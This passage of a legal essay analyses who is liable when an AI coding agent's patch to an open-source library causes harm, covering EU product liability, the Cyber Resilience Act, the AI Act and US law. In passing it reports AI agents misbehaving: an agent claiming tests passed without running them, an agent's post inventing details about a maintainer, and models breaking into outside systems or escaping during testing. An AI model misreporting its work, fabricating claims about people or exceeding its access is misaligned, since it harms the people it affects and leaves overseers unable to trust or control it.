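The rule could still matter as evidence. If Ana had told the maintainers she had reviewed the patch when she had never opened it, the customer's lawyer would bring that up. The project's rules might also help a court decide what a careful contributor would have done. A policy that requires people to read and understand the code would be more useful for this than one that only asks for an honest disclosure label.

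### The agent's developer

The recitals of the European Union's product liability directive treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers, so a commercial coding agent can be a product under the directive. A company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that such a company is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money that the agent loses.

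The customer would find it hard to connect the agent to the burn. The library is a component of the heater, but the agent is only a tool that someone used to write part of the library. She would have to show that the agent was defective and that this defect led to her injury.

She could point to a recital under which a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harm the product causes. She could also argue that the developer is no less liable because Ana, the maintainer and the company all missed the mistake. The developer would reply that everybody expects coding agents to make some mistakes, which is why people review their work. It could add that the recitals exclude "the mere source code of software" from the definition of a product, and that the agent supplied source code.

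Neither side has an obviously winning argument. The customer's argument would be stronger if the agent had reported that tests passed when it never ran them, since that is harder to excuse as an ordinary bug. She has little reason to sue the developer while the heater company can pay. The company might try to recover its costs from the developer afterwards, but it would have the same difficulty proving that the agent was defective.

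If Ana had used a free agent such as OpenClaw with a model she ran at home, there might be no commercial manufacturer to sue.

### Security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and connected devices. Authorities can fine manufacturers up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines don't go to injured customers, but under the Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered.

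Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from most duties unless someone substantially modifies them. This exemption would cover a heater sold in January 2027 but not one first marketed in 2028.

Its manufacturer would have to exercise due diligence over every outside component, including free ones. The recitals suggest checking whether a component receives regular security updates, looking it up in vulnerability databases, or running extra security tests. They don't suggest finding out who or what wrote the code. Ana's library could pass the first two checks because it has an active maintainer and nobody has reported the flaw, so of the three, only extra security tests might find it.

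If the manufacturer did discover a vulnerability in the library, it would have to tell the maintainers and share any fix it had written. It would also have to keep a list of components, but the list need only include top-level dependencies. Such a list would have omitted the malicious package in the cryptocurrency project described earlier, which was one level further down.

Reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also cover products already on sale. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix is available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. Manufacturers report to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity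 agency. An accidental burn wouldn't trigger these duties, but an attacker who deliberately damaged files to overheat people's homes would.

The act doesn't apply to Ana, because she contributed code to a project that isn't under her responsibility. It also doesn't apply to the volunteer maintainer, as long as nobody makes money from supplying the library. The foundation may be an "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a documented security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some vulnerabilities and incidents, but authorities can't fine them for breaking these rules. Their reporting duties don't start until December 2027, because the article that creates them wasn't brought forward with the manufacturers' duties.

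### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates the supply and use of AI systems, and it doesn't compensate victims either. In the podcast interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains that the European Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information from the companies that develop these models, and fine them.

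According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect on the same day. It applies to developers of systems intended to interact directly with people. That could cover an agent that writes to maintainers, as "Kai Gritun" did. But a developer might argue that its agent was intended to interact only with the user who launched it.

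Manita and Amari call LLVM's rule stricter than Article 14, the act's article on human oversight, which probably doesn't apply to most agent-authored patches. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or decide who gets credit, and an ordinary coding agent isn't on the act's list of them. Mills reports that even for the listed systems, the EU has postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027.

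The two rules also have different aims. Article 14 requires developers to design a system so that people can oversee it, while LLVM's policy requires the person using a tool to review its output. If a company put Ana's library into software that screens job applicants, Article 14 would require human oversight of the screening, not of how each line of the library was written. Manita and Amari acknowledge part of this difference when they contrast a capacity for oversight with demonstrated understanding. Their argument is still useful as a comparison of two ideas of oversight.

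They also suggest that the act can't deal with an agent as the "deployer", the party using the system. But the act defines a deployer as a person or organisation, so the operator is the obvious candidate. The definition does leave a gap, because it excludes personal, non-professional use. If MJ Rathbun's operator was running a hobby experiment, as the operator claimed, the act's duties for deployers probably wouldn't apply.

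### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Product Liability Directive, so the customer would rely mainly on state law. Most states hold commercial sellers strictly liable for defective products, which again makes the heater company the obvious defendant. To win a negligence claim against Ana, the customer would have to prove that she owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused them harm. Courts often reject negligence claims between strangers over purely financial losses, so a business that lost only money would find it harder to win than someone who was burned.

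A court can't hold the agent liable, because it isn't a legal person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Ana could still argue that she took reasonable care, or that her patch didn't cause the injury.

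Computer-misuse law fits agents less well. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, largely covers people who intentionally access computers without authorisation. It allows some victims to sue, but not over negligently designed software, so it wouldn't help the heater's owner. It might not help the company whose database Anthropic's model entered either, since the testers meant to attack a fictional target. That company would probably do better to argue that Anthropic was negligent in leaving the internet connection open.

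In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon argued that the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. If courts accept that argument, website owners could have a legal way to keep agents out. A project that bans agents would be in a weaker position than Amazon, because it usually receives pull requests through GitHub, which decides who may have an account.

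Shambaugh might have had a defamation claim over the invented details in MJ Rathbun's post, but he would have needed to identify the operator and prove they were at fault.

### Who should bear the cost?

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would naturally hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

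Both arguments are incomplete. If a commercial AI product physically injures someone, the Product Liability Directive already treats its maker much like the maker of a charger. The AI Act lets authorities fine a company but doesn't compensate the victim. The larger gaps concern financial losses, harm to businesses, and agents that escape during testing. A manufacturer can avoid liability under the directive by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, which may be true of a model still being tested. Van Sparrentak wants a law that also covers testing and development. Stanciuc adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks autonomously, after his company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

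There is a good case for making AI developers pay more. They earn money from their agents, hold many of the records, and can correct a fault for all their users. Having to pay for the damage would give them a stronger reason to fix faults. Ana can check only her own patches, and the volunteer maintainer earns nothing from the agent or the heater.

On the other side, the agent's developer could not have known that a compression library would one day control a heater. Broad liability could lead developers to raise prices or refuse useful work on widely used libraries, and it would not reach hobbyists who run open models at home. The heater company knew what its product did, could test the library in the heater, and could include the cost of insurance in the price.

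It seems right that the customer can claim from the manufacturer first, because the company chose to put the library in a heater and is easy for her to find. A small manufacturer may reasonably object that it uses hundreds of free packages and can't inspect them all. Making it liable gives it a reason to test the library, but not necessarily to pay the person who maintains it. The case for holding AI developers liable is stronger when an agent breaks into a stranger's systems during a test, because then no other business has chosen to sell the result.
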